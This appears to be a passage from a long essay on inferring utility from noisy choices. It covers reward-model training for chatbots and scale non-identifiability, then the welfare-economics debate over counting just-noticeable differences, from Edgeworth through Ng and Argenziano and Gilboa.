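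So they repeated the comparison with lognormal distributions, which keep the same shape when multiplied together. One model had correlated tastes and no variation in noise. The other had uncorrelated tastes and such large variation in noise that a traveller one standard deviation above the median in consistency had less than a sixth of the median traveller's noise. Each model had five parameters, and the log-likelihoods were −9,326.70 and −9,326.45. The same choices support two different accounts of these travellers, and I don't see how a larger sample would have helped. Davis, Burton and Kragt say in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* that researchers have nevertheless published misreadings of coefficients that depend on an arbitrary normalisation.

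Hess and Rose recommend tying the noise scale to something measurable about the person or the task, or adding a second kind of data. Response times are one candidate. Measuring the gap independently would remove the difficulty entirely. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew every gap. The slopes of the participants' choice curves ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, which corresponds to noise scales from 2.2 down to 0.37. People facing identical gaps can therefore differ sixfold in noise, at least when judging angles. No comparable measurement exists for how much better one reply to a grieving user is than another.

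### One rater, many noise scales

We have so far given each rater a single noise scale, but a rater's noise probably varies from prompt to prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every prompt its own scale. The proof above then applies to each prompt separately. We could double a rater's utilities and noise on one prompt, leave the others alone, and her choices would look the same.

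Suppose a rater compares two pancake recipes, one of which omits the salt. The utility gap is 1, and because the omission is easy to spot, her noise scale is 0.5. She then compares two explanations of tenancy law, one with a subtle error that could cost the user a deposit. The utility gap is 3, but she isn't a lawyer and her noise scale is 3. She picks the better recipe 88% of the time and the better legal explanation 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices gives the recipes a reward gap of 2 and the legal explanations a gap of 1, although the legal error matters three times as much. Since each point of reward gap multiplies the odds of the better response by the same factor, training would push the chatbot harder towards the better recipe than towards the better legal explanation.

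A reward model's zero point can also differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, therefore advises developers to judge a reward model by its accuracy, calibration and effects on behaviour rather than treat its raw score as an absolute utility.

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from ones that are "hard because hidden". An even split between two responses may mean they are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way raters seldom have time to notice. Standard training treats both cases as a small gap in quality. Xing's model multiplies the gap by the attention the rater gives it, which amounts to dividing by s, and adds a term for habits such as favouring whichever response comes first.

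Noise that varies only between prompts can't be detected in the usual data. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry formula can fit every prompt perfectly while the unit changes from one to the next. Noise that varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt is easier to detect, because log-odds should add up across pairs. In one of Xing's examples, with numbers added, responses A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise scale is 2.5 for A against B, 5 for A against C, and 0.5 for B against C. The rater picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. Given her choices between A and B and between B and C, Bradley–Terry would predict that she picks A over C 92% of the time. No set of scores can fit all three rates. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit is about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.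 These scores rank B first, even though the rater prefers A to both of the others and most of her choices are correct for every pair.

A more flexible model would not let us recover the utilities from choices. Xing proves that if every pair may have its own noise scale, any utilities that put the responses in the right order fit the data equally well. If the rater may also have an unknown habit for each pair, the data do not determine even the order. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) estimates one standard deviation for each response, much as Thurstone did in his Case III. With that restriction, we can learn which responses are noisier than others, but not the overall unit.

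It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, and found more inconsistencies of this kind than chance would produce (p = 0.008). Ignoring them lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. The votes also came from many people asking many different things, so pooling them could have caused the inconsistencies even if attention did not vary. The test would not detect differences in units between prompts, so a good overall fit does not show that the units are the same.

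### If the noise is not logistic

The proof holds for noise of any shape, so choices would not reveal d or s separately under a different distribution. The shape does affect how a choice rate translates into d/s, and therefore how large one gap is relative to another for the same person.

For moderate preferences, the choice between logit and probit hardly matters. Doubling the noise turns a 90% preference into 75% if the noise is logistic and 74% if it is normal. For strong preferences, the shape of the noise distribution matters more. Suppose a rater picks A over B 75% of the time and C over D 99% of the time, with the same noise scale for both pairs. The utility gap between C and D is 4.2 times the gap between A and B if the noise is logistic, and 3.4 times if it is normal. If the difference between the errors is uniform, so that no error exceeds a fixed size, the ratio is about 2. With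 Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces enormous errors, the ratio is 32.

Comparisons among three or more responses could in principle distinguish these shapes, since each shape implies a different rule for how choice rates combine. But this requires many judgements of the same pairs, especially lopsided ones, where choice rates of 99% and 99.5% differ by one choice in two hundred. In the usual training data, a rater sees each pair once. How large a reward model makes strong preferences therefore depends heavily on the logistic curve, which developers use mainly because it is convenient.

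## Utilitarianism counted in just-noticeable differences

Choice rates show how strongly a person prefers one option in units of her own noise, but not how her unit compares with anyone else's. Some utilitarians have proposed counting everyone's just-noticeable difference (jnd) as the same amount of good. For noise of a given shape, a person's jnd is a fixed multiple of her noise scale s, so adding up jnds amounts to adding up everyone's decisiveness. Edgeworth assumed that jnds are equal across people. Nearly a century later, economists began trying to derive the same rule from premises that sound less controversial.

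### Edgeworth's first principle

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth wanted to apply mathematics to ethics as physicists apply it to matter. He expected readers to object that pleasure, unlike the quantities in physics, has no units. The economist William Stanley Jevons had given one person's utility two dimensions, intensity and time, and Edgeworth proposed measuring each in the smallest increments that the person can perceive. To compare groups of people, he added a third dimension, the number of people who have the experience. Anyone who feels one unit of intensity for one unit of time is to "count for one".

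We can measure how long a pleasure lasts with a clock and count the people who feel it with a census, so the only difficulty is measuring its intensity. Edgeworth's rule was that "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". If one pleasure is three perceivable steps above zero and another is one step above, an hour of the first for one person is worth an hour of the second for three people, or three hours of it for one.

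Edgeworth called this "a first principle incapable of proof" and compared it to the rule in probability theory of treating two outcomes as equally likely when we have no more reason to expect one than the other. The comparison is good, but it also shows how the principle might fail, since a die may be loaded even when people who know nothing about it sensibly give each face one chance in six.

In an appendix, Edgeworth offers something closer to an argument. Suppose a person prefers one just-perceivable increment of pleasure to another. She must find it more pleasant, and if she can perceive the difference, the larger increment contains at least two perceivable steps, which contradicts the assumption that it was only one. Edgeworth admits that this is not a deduction. The argument has some force when one person compares two of her own pleasures. But nobody feels both Vera's smallest increment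 and Owen's, so nobody can prefer one to the other.

Edgeworth was replying to Jevons, who compared a person's pleasures with each other but refused to compare them with someone else's. Edgeworth thought the first kind of comparison already needed an unprovable equation between increments of pleasure, and that the second needed only another of the same sort. He imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that continuously records the height of a person's pleasure, so that her happiness over a day is the area under the curve. We have to infer other people's pleasures, but he suggested that many rough measurements could make up for this. They would help with random errors, but not if Vera's steps were all twice as valuable as Owen's, because every measurement would miss the difference in the same way. Edgeworth himself wrote that the equation holds only "in the limit of perfect evolution".

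Measuring everyone's pleasure in equal units does not lead to equal shares of wealth. Edgeworth compared the problem to dividing fuel among engines of different efficiency. He assumed that each extra bit of wealth adds less pleasure than the one before, and gave each bit to the person who would gain most from it. People with the greatest capacity for pleasure therefore receive wealth first, and the next group starts to receive it once the first group's gains have shrunk to match its own. Suppose two people divide 100 pounds a week. One notices a 5% change in income and the other only a 10% change, and both follow Fechner's logarithmic law. The total number of noticeable steps is highest when the first person gets about 66 pounds and the second about 34.

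Edgeworth went much further. He thought capacity for pleasure rises with "evolution" and deduced that people below a certain capacity should have no children, though he added that such abstract rules would need modifying in practice. He had not counted anyone's jnds. He based his ranking of people on his beliefs about heredity and refinement, and he could not have derived it from the equality of jnds alone.

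### Grains of sugar and semiorders

Edgeworth's increments were feelings, which an observer cannot see. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, applied the idea of limited discrimination to preferences. Economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone indifferent between A and B and between B and C must be indifferent between A and C. Luce's counterexample was that people care how much sugar is in their coffee, even though nobody can taste a single extra grain. If indifference were transitive, they would be indifferent between any two amounts of sugar, because one amount can be reached from the other a grain at a time.

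A semiorder allows for this. It represents a person's preferences with a utility function u and a threshold δ, which is her jnd measured on the utility scale. She prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) − u(y) > δ

and is indifferent if the gap is δ or less in either direction. This covers two rather different states of mind, as Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, point out. She may be unable to tell two cups of coffee apart, or she may know perfectly well that one cup is tea and the other coffee and judge them equally good. Either way, the model gives the two options utilities that are close together.

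The threshold makes utility much less arbitrary than an ordinal scale does. Suppose a woman who likes sweet coffee can just notice the step from no sugar to 1 gram, then from 1 gram to 2.5, then from 2.5 to 4.5. If we set δ at 1 and u at 0 for unsweetened coffee, the other three cups must have utilities of 1, 2 and 3. We can still draw any rising curve between 0 and 1 gram, but that curve then determines the rest of the scale. If she can just tell 1.7 grams from half a gram, for instance, the utility of 1.7 grams must be one more than the utility of half a gram.

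The utilities are almost cardinal. If x is between four and five thresholds better than y, and y is between one and two thresholds better than z, every utility function with that threshold agrees that the first gap is larger. We can't rank a gap of 1.2 thresholds against a gap of 1.8, because both are between one and two.

The model produces these utilities because it uses the same δ everywhere on the scale. If we relabelled the four cups 0, 1, 4 and 9 and let the threshold grow from 1 to 3 to 5, the model would predict exactly the same choices. We can infer from the woman's choices how many noticeable steps lie between two cups, but we need a further assumption to say that each step benefits her equally, just as Fechner did to say that each step was an equal increase in sensation.

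Comparing two people takes one more assumption. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) rescale each person's utilities and threshold together so that everyone's threshold is 1. This changes no one's choices. If one person then prefers x to y by two jnds and another prefers y to x by one, the first preference can meaningfully be called stronger, in the sense that it contains more jnds. They add that it does not follow that society must choose x, since that conclusion requires an ethical premise.

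### Ng's majority criterion

John Harsanyi argued in 1955, from assumptions about rational choice under risk, that social welfare is a weighted sum of people's utilities. But his argument does not fix the weights. *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (Ng 1990) explains that making them equal requires assuming that everybody counts alike and finding a common unit in which to measure their utilities. In *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a premise about majorities. He wanted to derive both the equal weights and the unit from this premise and the fact that people cannot notice very small differences.

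He called it the Weak Majority Preference criterion. Take any two situations x and y, and suppose that nobody prefers y to x.

- If the number of people, N, is even and at least N/2 of them prefer x to y, social welfare is higher in x.
- If N is odd, at least (N − 1)/2 of them prefer x to y, and at least one other person's utility is no lower in x than in y, social welfare is again higher in x.

This is less obvious than it sounds. Half the population prefers x and nobody prefers the alternative, but a person prefers one situation to another only if her utility is higher there by more than her jnd. The other half may therefore be slightly worse off in x without knowing it.

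A short proof uses four people, with each person's utility measured in her own jnds. A person notices a change of more than 1 but not a change of exactly 1. All four start at 10. First, persons 1 and 2 each gain 1 while persons 3 and 4 each lose 1. Then persons 1 and 3 each gain 1 while persons 2 and 4 each lose 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
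| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| After the first change | 11 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 40 |
| After the second change | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 40 |

The first change leaves welfare the same if welfare changes continuously with people's utilities. Suppose persons 1 and 2 had gained 1.01 jnds instead of 1. They would have noticed and approved, persons 3 and 4 would have noticed nothing, and by the criterion welfare would have risen. If instead persons 3 and 4 had lost 1.01 jnds while persons 1 and 2 gained exactly 1, welfare would have fallen. The same conclusions follow with 1.001 or 1.0001 in place of 1.01. The change in the table is the limit of both cases, so by continuity it can neither raise nor lower welfare.

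The second change also leaves welfare unchanged, for the same reason, though a different half of the population gains. Persons 2 and 3 are now back where they started, person 1 is up two jnds and person 4 is down two. Persons 1 and 4 both notice the difference, but welfare is the same as at the start. The argument doesn't depend on who they are or how well off they are, so we can move two jnds from anyone to anyone else, as often as we like, without affecting welfare. For example, welfare is the same whether the four people have 10 jnds each or one has 16 and the others have 8 each. If we also accept that welfare rises when one person gains and nobody loses, the better situation is always the one with more jnds in total.

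(The proof moves utility in lumps of two jnds. To stop the welfare function from doing something odd on a smaller scale, Ng also assumed that it was differentiable and either quasi-concave or quasi-convex, which roughly means that its contour lines curve in only one direction.)

Combining the two changes requires social indifference to be transitive, although individual indifference isn't, as the coffee example shows. Ng and Singer (1990) argue in *An argument for utilitarianism* that the social indifference in the proof can be chained because it is exact. Unlike a coffee drinker's indifference, it doesn't come from failing to notice a difference. This seems right if one accepts that welfare is a continuous quantity with exact levels.

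The more vulnerable part is the premise. *Ng and Singer on Utilitarianism*, a 1983 critical comment on an earlier version of the argument, still calls the criterion "seemingly innocuous". But the criterion is certainly sensitive to the fraction of people who must notice a gain. If that fraction were three quarters instead of half, a welfare function that counted person 4's jnds double would satisfy the criterion, since three noticed gains outweigh even her unnoticed loss, and equal weights would no longer follow. If it were one quarter, welfare would have to rise when one person gained slightly more than a jnd and the other three lost one each. After each of the four had taken a turn as the winner, all of them would be nearly two jnds worse off, though every step had counted as an improvement. *The utilitarian criterion, finite sensibility, and the weak majority preference principle*, an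 independent analysis of Ng's approach, reaches a similar conclusion in general terms. It finds that utilitarianism follows necessarily only for very special choices of the value premise, and only if people's underlying preferences are already cardinal.

The criterion also takes no account of how well off anyone is. Suppose persons 1 and 2 are thriving and persons 3 and 4 are miserable. If the first two noticeably gain and the other two unnoticeably lose, welfare must rise under the criterion. Someone who gives priority to the worst off will reject the criterion itself, before any theorem is proved. Ng replies that such people are discounting twice. Utilities already reflect that a pound does less for the rich than for the poor, so the utilities of the well off should not be discounted again. He also wants any effects of inequality on crime or social harmony to be counted in people's utilities.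 This is a fair warning against confusing utility with income, but I don't think it will persuade an opponent who keeps the two apart and believes that relieving misery matters more than adding the same number of jnds to a happy life.

### Argenziano and Gilboa's Consistency axiom

Argenziano and Gilboa derive the same sum without mentioning majorities. In their model of an economy, each person i receives a bundle of goods and has a semiorder over bundles, with utility uᵢ and threshold δᵢ. Society has a semiorder over complete allocations of bundles to people, with utility u₀ and threshold δ₀, so a social planner also treats some differences as too small to matter.

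Their one substantive axiom is Consistency. Hold everybody else's bundle fixed and change only person i's. Society prefers the allocation in which she gets x to the one in which she gets y *if and only if* she prefers x to y. They prove that, given some technical conditions, this is equivalent to two things. Social utility is a continuous function of individual utilities that rises with each of them, and for allocations that differ by whole numbers of jnds for each person,

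u₀ = c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ) · uᵢ

where c is a constant. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to her jnd. If Ann's jnd is 1 on her utility scale and Ben's is 5 on his, a gain of 3 for Ann and a gain of 10 for Ben contribute 3 and 2 social jnds, or 5 altogether.

Argenziano and Gilboa call this weighted utilitarianism, whereas Ng calls his own result unweighted. Ng explains that the two results differ only in the units they start from. He measures everyone's utility in jnds from the beginning, so he needs no weights, while Argenziano and Gilboa start from arbitrary scales and use weights to convert them to jnds.

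The "if" half of Consistency is hard to dispute. When Ann prefers her new bundle and nobody else's bundle has changed, society should prefer it too. But this rules out very little. Society could count Ann's jnds three times, or even use a formula that isn't a sum, and still agree with her whenever she has a preference.

By the "only if" half, society must be indifferent when Ann can't tell the difference. If she moves up by exactly one jnd, she has no preference, so society can't have one either, and social utility rises by at most δ₀. If she moves up by slightly more than one jnd, she prefers the change, so society must prefer it too, and social utility rises by more than δ₀. Because u₀ is continuous, one jnd for Ann must be worth exactly δ₀. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so their units are equal. Since Ann's jnd is worth δ₀ whatever Ben has, their contributions must add up, which rules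 out counting her gains for more when he is rich.

This argument only covers changes of whole jnds in each person's utility, so the formula holds on what Argenziano and Gilboa call a *jnd-grid*. Between grid points, we know only that social utility rises continuously. If Ann and Ben each gain half a jnd, the total gain could be 0.1 social jnds or 1.9. This limitation matters because a policy that affects millions of people slightly may not move any of them by a whole jnd.

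They suggest filling the gaps by defining a jnd at every success rate from 50% to 100% and requiring Consistency at each one. Near 50% the jnds become tiny, so the grid becomes very fine. They note that this would need further axioms to connect the different rates. It also requires everybody's noise to have the same shape. Suppose Ida's noise is logistic and Karl's is normal, and their jnds at 75% are equal. At 99%, Ida's jnd is about 21% larger than Karl's. Society would have to treat one jnd for Ida as equal to one jnd for Karl at both rates, which is impossible. If we use a single rate instead, Karl gets the same weight as Ida at 75% and about 21% more at 99%. Consistency gives no reason to prefer 75%, which is just the rate psychologists usually pick.

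Consistency requires society to be no more sensitive than the individual. Argenziano and Gilboa describe social indifference as "too close to be worth worrying about" and give the example of rounding tax returns to the nearest whole number. That seems reasonable for a few cents, but less so for a harm the person cannot perceive. Suppose someone's tap water contains a trace of lead that she cannot taste. If her choices depend only on taste, society must be indifferent between clean and contaminated water for her. One could extend the model over time, as Argenziano and Gilboa recommend when people's tastes change, and count the jnds she loses when she falls ill. Or one could use the preferences she would have if she knew about the lead. Both seem sensible, but they require information that her choice between two glasses does not provide.

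### Unnoticed transfers and Ng's replies

Argenziano and Gilboa think their axiom is easier to accept than Ng's. His criterion counts people, so addition seems to be there from the start. It also requires sorting people by whether their utility differences exceed their jnds, which again comes close to the sum he wants to derive. Ng rejects both objections. He says that most voting rules count the people for and against, and that his criterion counts only people, while the number of jnds comes in with the theorem, as it does in theirs. He adds that checking that everyone else's bundle is exactly unchanged is much harder than counting two groups.

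The third complaint is about unnoticed losses. In a society of two people, one cent might pass from someone who does not notice the loss to someone who notices the gain. Half the population prefers the transfer and nobody opposes it, so welfare rises by Ng's criterion. Argenziano and Gilboa find this a little like deception, and point out that losses too small to notice now may become noticeable later. Consistency does not imply that welfare rises in this case, because it applies only when a single person's bundle changes.

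Ng answers that if the transfer has no hidden costs or bad incentives, it really is an improvement, and that Argenziano and Gilboa's own theorem supports this. He is very nearly right about the theorem. Raising the first person by one jnd and lowering the second by one leaves social utility unchanged, so if the first gains more than a jnd and the second loses less than one, social utility must rise. If the increase is too small to pass society's threshold, society counts as indifferent. But once the first person gains more than two jnds, society must prefer the transfer, so the theorem implies the uncomfortable case that Argenziano and Gilboa kept out of their axiom.

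In a larger scheme, everybody gives one cent to the same person. Argenziano and Gilboa show that a rule approving this whenever only the recipient notices would lead to cycles, since we could keep changing the recipient. Ng points out that his criterion does not approve the scheme, because far fewer than half the people noticeably gain. His final sum also counts the small losses. If a million people each lose a thousandth of a jnd, the recipient has to gain more than a thousand jnds to outweigh these losses.

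Ng himself objects that consistency is compelling only if people care about nothing except their own private goods. If Ben's new bundle contains cigarettes and Ann sits next to him, she is worse off even though her bundle hasn't changed, so society shouldn't simply adopt Ben's preference. The axiom also leaves out public goods, which everyone shares. (A chatbot's way of answering is closer to a public good than a private one, since a developer trains one model for many users.) Ng fixes this by holding other people's *utility levels* constant instead of their bundles. The same proof then works, and the result covers any kind of social choice.

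The repair undermines Argenziano and Gilboa's most striking claim, which is that ordinary consumer choices contain enough information to compare different people's gains, without surveys or a planner's intuition. An economist can check that Ann's groceries are the same as yesterday, but it is harder to check that her utility is the same, and Ng accepts that consumer data would no longer be enough. Even for private goods, he thinks that market data are usually too coarse to reveal anyone's jnds and that experiments would be needed.

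Choices supply only the number of jnds, however good the data. The rule that one person's jnd counts for as much as another's comes from the axioms. Ng introduces it by letting any half of the population balance any other half. Argenziano and Gilboa introduce it by giving society a single threshold that applies whoever is affected, and they acknowledge that this implicitly compares different people's jnds. They also describe a version of their theorem in which society notices every difference, however small. That version has to replace the "only if" half of Consistency with an axiom that society is indifferent to which person receives an improvement of one jnd, which restates Edgeworth's principle. They defend this axiom with examples, such as a disabled driver who feels every extra step from the car park, but admit that the principle looks much less fair in the case of a wine connoisseur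 with a very fine palate.

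## Whether one noticeable step is worth the same to everyone

Edgeworth, Ng, and Argenziano and Gilboa all count one person's jnd as equal to anyone else's. Their axioms make this premise hard to judge directly, so it helps to consider how it applies to particular people. Counting jnds sometimes gives the answer most of us would give anyway, but sometimes it favours people who notice finer differences over people who have more at stake.

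### Parking spaces and dollars

Argenziano and Gilboa imagine two colleagues, Jim and Bob, who both want the only reserved parking space beside their building. Jim has used a wheelchair since an accident, while Bob can walk. Most people would give Jim the space because it is harder for him to get around the campus. Counting jnds gives the same answer, since Bob wouldn't notice climbing two extra steps and Jim certainly would. They make the same argument about an old man carrying a heavy bag beside a young athlete. Taking the bag would be "no big deal" for the athlete, which they translate as very few jnds.

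In these examples, the person who notices more also minds more. Suppose instead that Bob notices every step because he counts them for exercise, but enjoys the walk. The space should still go to Jim, so our judgement seems to depend on how much each man minds walking.

It would also be hard to use their choices to measure how much they mind. Both men would take the nearer space almost every time, so we would have to offer them pairs of spaces that differ by only a few metres. Bob might then exaggerate. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that people can't easily fake sensitivity, because someone who can't detect a small difference can't respond to it, and that pretending to be less sensitive only lowers a person's weight. This is right for a test with a correct answer, such as which of two weights is heavier, but Bob can look at a map and pick the nearer space every time, whether or not he cares.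 They also suggest that a planner could assign utilities to people without measuring them, as governments arguably do when they support the poor, but the planner would then be making the comparison that jnds were supposed to supply.

Money is a better case for the theory. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a starving person notices even ten cents' worth of bread, while someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day is unlikely to notice another dollar's worth. If both people notice a 5% change, an extra $20 a day gives someone living on $20 about 14 noticeable steps, and someone living on $500 less than one. This supports progressive taxation without separately assuming that the poor need money more. Argenziano and Gilboa stress that whether people notice changes this way is a question for psychologists.

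However, the result depends on what the two people compare. If we offer the rich person $501 or $500 in cash, she will take the $501 every time, and so will the poor person. Choices between sums of money would therefore suggest that both are extremely sensitive to a dollar. To get the intended result, we have to ask whether the rich person would notice the difference an extra dollar makes to how she lives.

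Argenziano and Gilboa also use just noticeable differences (jnds) to describe markets. If everyone's jnds follow Weber's law and people are equally sensitive to at least one good, such as savings for their children, a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of jnds. Each person's weight is proportional to how much of that good she has. They call this "one dollar, one vote". An extra dollar buys a rich person few jnds, but each of those jnds has a large weight.

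Ng accepts that a dollar does more for the poor, yet he thinks governments should treat all dollars equally when they assess a single project. Suppose a project costs the poor $5 million and benefits the rich by $8 million. If the government also taxes the rich $7 million more and gives the poor $6 million more, both groups end up $1 million ahead, even though $1 million is lost in the transfer. On this view, we need to compare people's utilities only when setting the general level of redistribution. This sensibly avoids many difficult comparisons, but the poor are better off only if the government actually makes the transfer.

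### The wine connoisseur

Suppose we have one excellent and one ordinary bottle of wine to divide between a connoisseur and a beginner. The connoisseur detects many steps in quality between them and the beginner few or none, so counting jnds gives the excellent bottle to the connoisseur. Argenziano and Gilboa concede that such results can seem "counter-intuitive if not blatantly outrageous", and suggest that this is because the connoisseur probably owes her palate to years of drinking good wine, a chance the beginner never had.

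Their reply is to include the future. In their two-period model, a person's utility from good wine, measured in jnds, is

A · log(1 + w₁) + [A + B · (1 − exp(−w₁))] · log(1 + w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the amounts she drinks in the two periods, A is her initial sensitivity and B is how much she can learn. Ordinary wine adds the same for everyone. The term in square brackets is her sensitivity in the second period, which grows with what she drank in the first.

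Suppose there are four good bottles a year. The connoisseur has A = 20 and nothing left to learn, while the beginner has A = 0 and B = 20. If the beginner gets one bottle in the first year, the connoisseur loses about 4.5 jnds and the beginner gains nothing yet, but his sensitivity rises to 12.6. In the second year, the best division gives him about 1.3 bottles and the connoisseur 2.7, and the total is about 4.5 jnds higher than if she had drunk all four. Educating him therefore roughly breaks even over two years and gives a clear net gain if his taste lasts longer. Argenziano and Gilboa extend the idea to exposing children to the arts, which may be worth funding even if only some of them acquire the taste.

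This is a good answer to the claim that counting jnds must favour people who are already refined, but not to the complaint about fairness, because the beginner gets the bottle only as an investment. If he is too old to learn, the connoisseur gets everything. Perhaps that is acceptable when the beginner cannot tell the wines apart, since the ordinary bottle is then just as good for him.

A harder case is to compare the connoisseur's thirty steps between two wines with another person's ten steps of relief from a toothache. The rule gives priority to the better wine. Educating the person with the toothache would not help. To reject that ranking, we have to say that a step in wine is worth less than a step in pain relief.

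### People who notice little and feel strongly

In 1952, the statistician Leo Goodman and the economist Harry Markowitz proposed a voting rule based on a similar idea. Each person sorts the options into levels, with each level just distinguishable from the next. Moving up one level counts the same for everyone, and society chooses the option with the highest total.

Kenneth Arrow objected that if every noticeable step counts the same, a slight difference in sensitivity could justify a very unequal division of goods. Suppose one person notices each additional unit of some good and another notices only each additional 1.1 units, however much they already have. Every unit produces more steps if it goes to the first person, so the rule would give her all of it. Weber's law would make the division less extreme, but still unequal.

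One of Amartya Sen's two further objections was that the number of levels we can observe depends on which options exist. If a café sells only tea and coffee, a customer can show at most two levels. If it starts selling cocoa, which she ranks between them, the gap between tea and coffee doubles from one level to two, although her feelings about both drinks haven't changed. Choice rates reduce this problem. In the logit model, if she picks tea over coffee 88% of the time, her decisiveness is 2 whatever else is on the menu.

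Sen's other objection was that levels may not mean the same thing to different people. Some people find almost everything either wonderful or dreadful, while others make many fine distinctions without feeling strongly about any of them. Suppose Nadia has only two levels, dreadful and wonderful, and Marcus has ten. Moving Nadia from dreadful to wonderful counts as one step, while moving Marcus from his fifth level to his seventh counts as two, so the rule favours Marcus even if his gain is only from a dull evening to a fairly pleasant one.

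A defender might reply that strong feelings usually produce more steps, because someone who goes from misery to delight passes through many distinguishable states. This is plausible for a pain that fades slowly. The defender could also add up jnds over time, as in the wine example, so that a dreadful state lasting weeks would count for more than a brief one. But neither reply covers someone whose feelings jump between two extremes and last as long as Marcus's milder ones. The defender also can't say that Nadia's single step must be small because it is only one step, since that is the premise in dispute.

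### Ng and Singer and their critics

Ng's majority criterion was meant to persuade people who did not already accept such premises. Under this criterion, a change is an improvement if at least half the population prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Ng and Singer presented it to philosophers in 1981, in *An Argument for Utilitarianism*, hoping to derive the principle of utility from it. Many utilitarians had followed Jeremy Bentham in thinking that nobody could prove that principle.

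In his reply, *Ng and Singer on Utilitarianism* (Canadian Journal of Philosophy, 1983), David Gordon calls the argument ingenious but rejects the derivation. Ng and Singer maintain, in an answer with the same title, that he confused assuming a social ordering with assuming a utilitarian one. Besides continuity, they assume only that society can rank any two situations consistently once it knows everyone's utilities. They admit that someone who refuses to rank consistently can avoid their conclusion, but they see no good reason to refuse when all the relevant facts are known.

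This seems a fair defence of the derivation. In 1990, Ng and Singer defended it again and argued that measuring utility in jnds also answers objections about income inequality and people's differing capacities for enjoyment. They preferred their view to John Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to the worst off and might require most people to make large sacrifices for a negligible gain to a few.

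The derivation is valid, but the criterion is less mild than it sounds. The losers supposedly don't notice their losses, but with a jnd set at 75%, someone who picks y over x 74% of the time counts as having no preference. Suppose half a town picks x over y 76% of the time and the other half picks y over x 74% of the time. By the criterion, nobody prefers y, so x must be better. In the logit model, these choice rates are compatible with a utility gap of 1 for each person who gains from x and 5 for each person who loses, provided the losers' choices are noisy enough. The criterion lets the first half outweigh the second without any evidence about which half has more at stake.

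### Sweetness and pain in one person

Before comparing steps between people, we can ask whether one person's noticeable steps are all worth the same to her. Edgeworth's principle covers "all pleasures", so a just noticeable increase in the sweetness of her tea should be worth as much to her as a just noticeable easing of her toothache.

Suppose Clara can just detect one step of sweetness in her tea and one step of pain relief, and that each raises her utility by one threshold. Three steps of sweetness are then worth two thresholds more than one step of pain relief, so a semiorder with a single threshold implies that she prefers the sweeter tea. If she would rather have the pain relief, no utility function with a single threshold can represent her preferences.

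A person could reasonably prefer one just noticeable difference (jnd) of pain relief to one jnd of sweetness in her tea. If two cups of tea differ only in sweetness, she can detect a small difference that hardly matters to her. Pain comes and goes, so she may need a larger improvement before she can reliably say it has eased. In Thurstone's terms, the noise differs between the two kinds of comparison, so a jnd of pain relief would be a larger gain for her than a jnd of sweetness.

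If we replace the people in Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem with goods consumed by one person, the same axiom implies that her utility is a sum over the goods. They say this might not be a reasonable description of a consumer, because her just-noticeable difference for one good may depend on how much she has of another. They find the axiom more plausible between people, since Ann's sensitivity need not depend on what Ben consumes. This supports treating Ann's and Ben's contributions separately, but it does not show that a noticeable step is worth the same to both. Ng and Singer mention that when options differ in several ways, even one person's strict preferences may be intransitive, as Ng had shown in 1977. In that case, no single utility scale fits all of her choices.

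Edgeworth could answer that he was counting steps of *pleasure*, and that a noticeable change in sweetness may be only a small fraction of such a step. This would rescue the principle, but then we could not count the steps by testing how well people taste sugar.

### Moving the threshold from 75% to 90%

Ida's and Karl's relative weights depended on the success rate used to define a just noticeable difference, because their noise distributions had different shapes. With other shapes, raising the rate can change which of two people is more sensitive.

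Theo and Rosa are sharing a pot of tea. Theo wants 30 grams of sugar in it, and Rosa wants none. For each of them, we measure how much the sugar in two pots must differ for that person to choose the pot they prefer a given percentage of the time. For simplicity, we assume that each person's amount is the same anywhere between 0 and 30 grams.

| Success rate | Theo's jnd | Theo's steps | Rosa's jnd | Rosa's steps | Larger total |
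|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5 g | 12 | 3 g | 10 | With sugar |
| 90% | 7.5 g | 4 | 6 g | 5 | Without sugar |

These figures could easily arise. Rosa's noise is logistic. Theo has a finer palate, but his attention wanders and he guesses in about 19% of comparisons. He therefore does well on small differences but never gets much above 90%, even on large ones. If we set the threshold at 95%, he has no jnd at all, and we can no longer count his preference under the rule.

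Neither person's feelings about tea change between the two rows, but the rule's verdict does.

### What a jnd might measure

These cases are confusing partly because a jnd can measure a person's perception, her feelings or her choices.

*Fineness of perception* is how small a difference in the world a person can detect. Experimenters can measure it when they know the right answer, as with weights or sugar. But perception alone seems to have no ethical importance. Ng argues that we can imagine creatures that perceive light without feeling pleasure or pain, and thinks many simpler animals are probably like this. In his view, nothing would matter morally in a world with only such creatures. They could have excellent eyesight, and so many perceptual jnds, without anything being good or bad for them.

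*Fineness of feeling* is how small a change in her own pleasure or pain a person can notice. Edgeworth's measure depends on it, because he counts just-perceivable increments of pleasure. But noticing a feeling is still different from having it. Someone who has practised attending to her moods may detect small changes that another person would miss, so her moods would contain more noticeable steps even if both people's moods vary equally.

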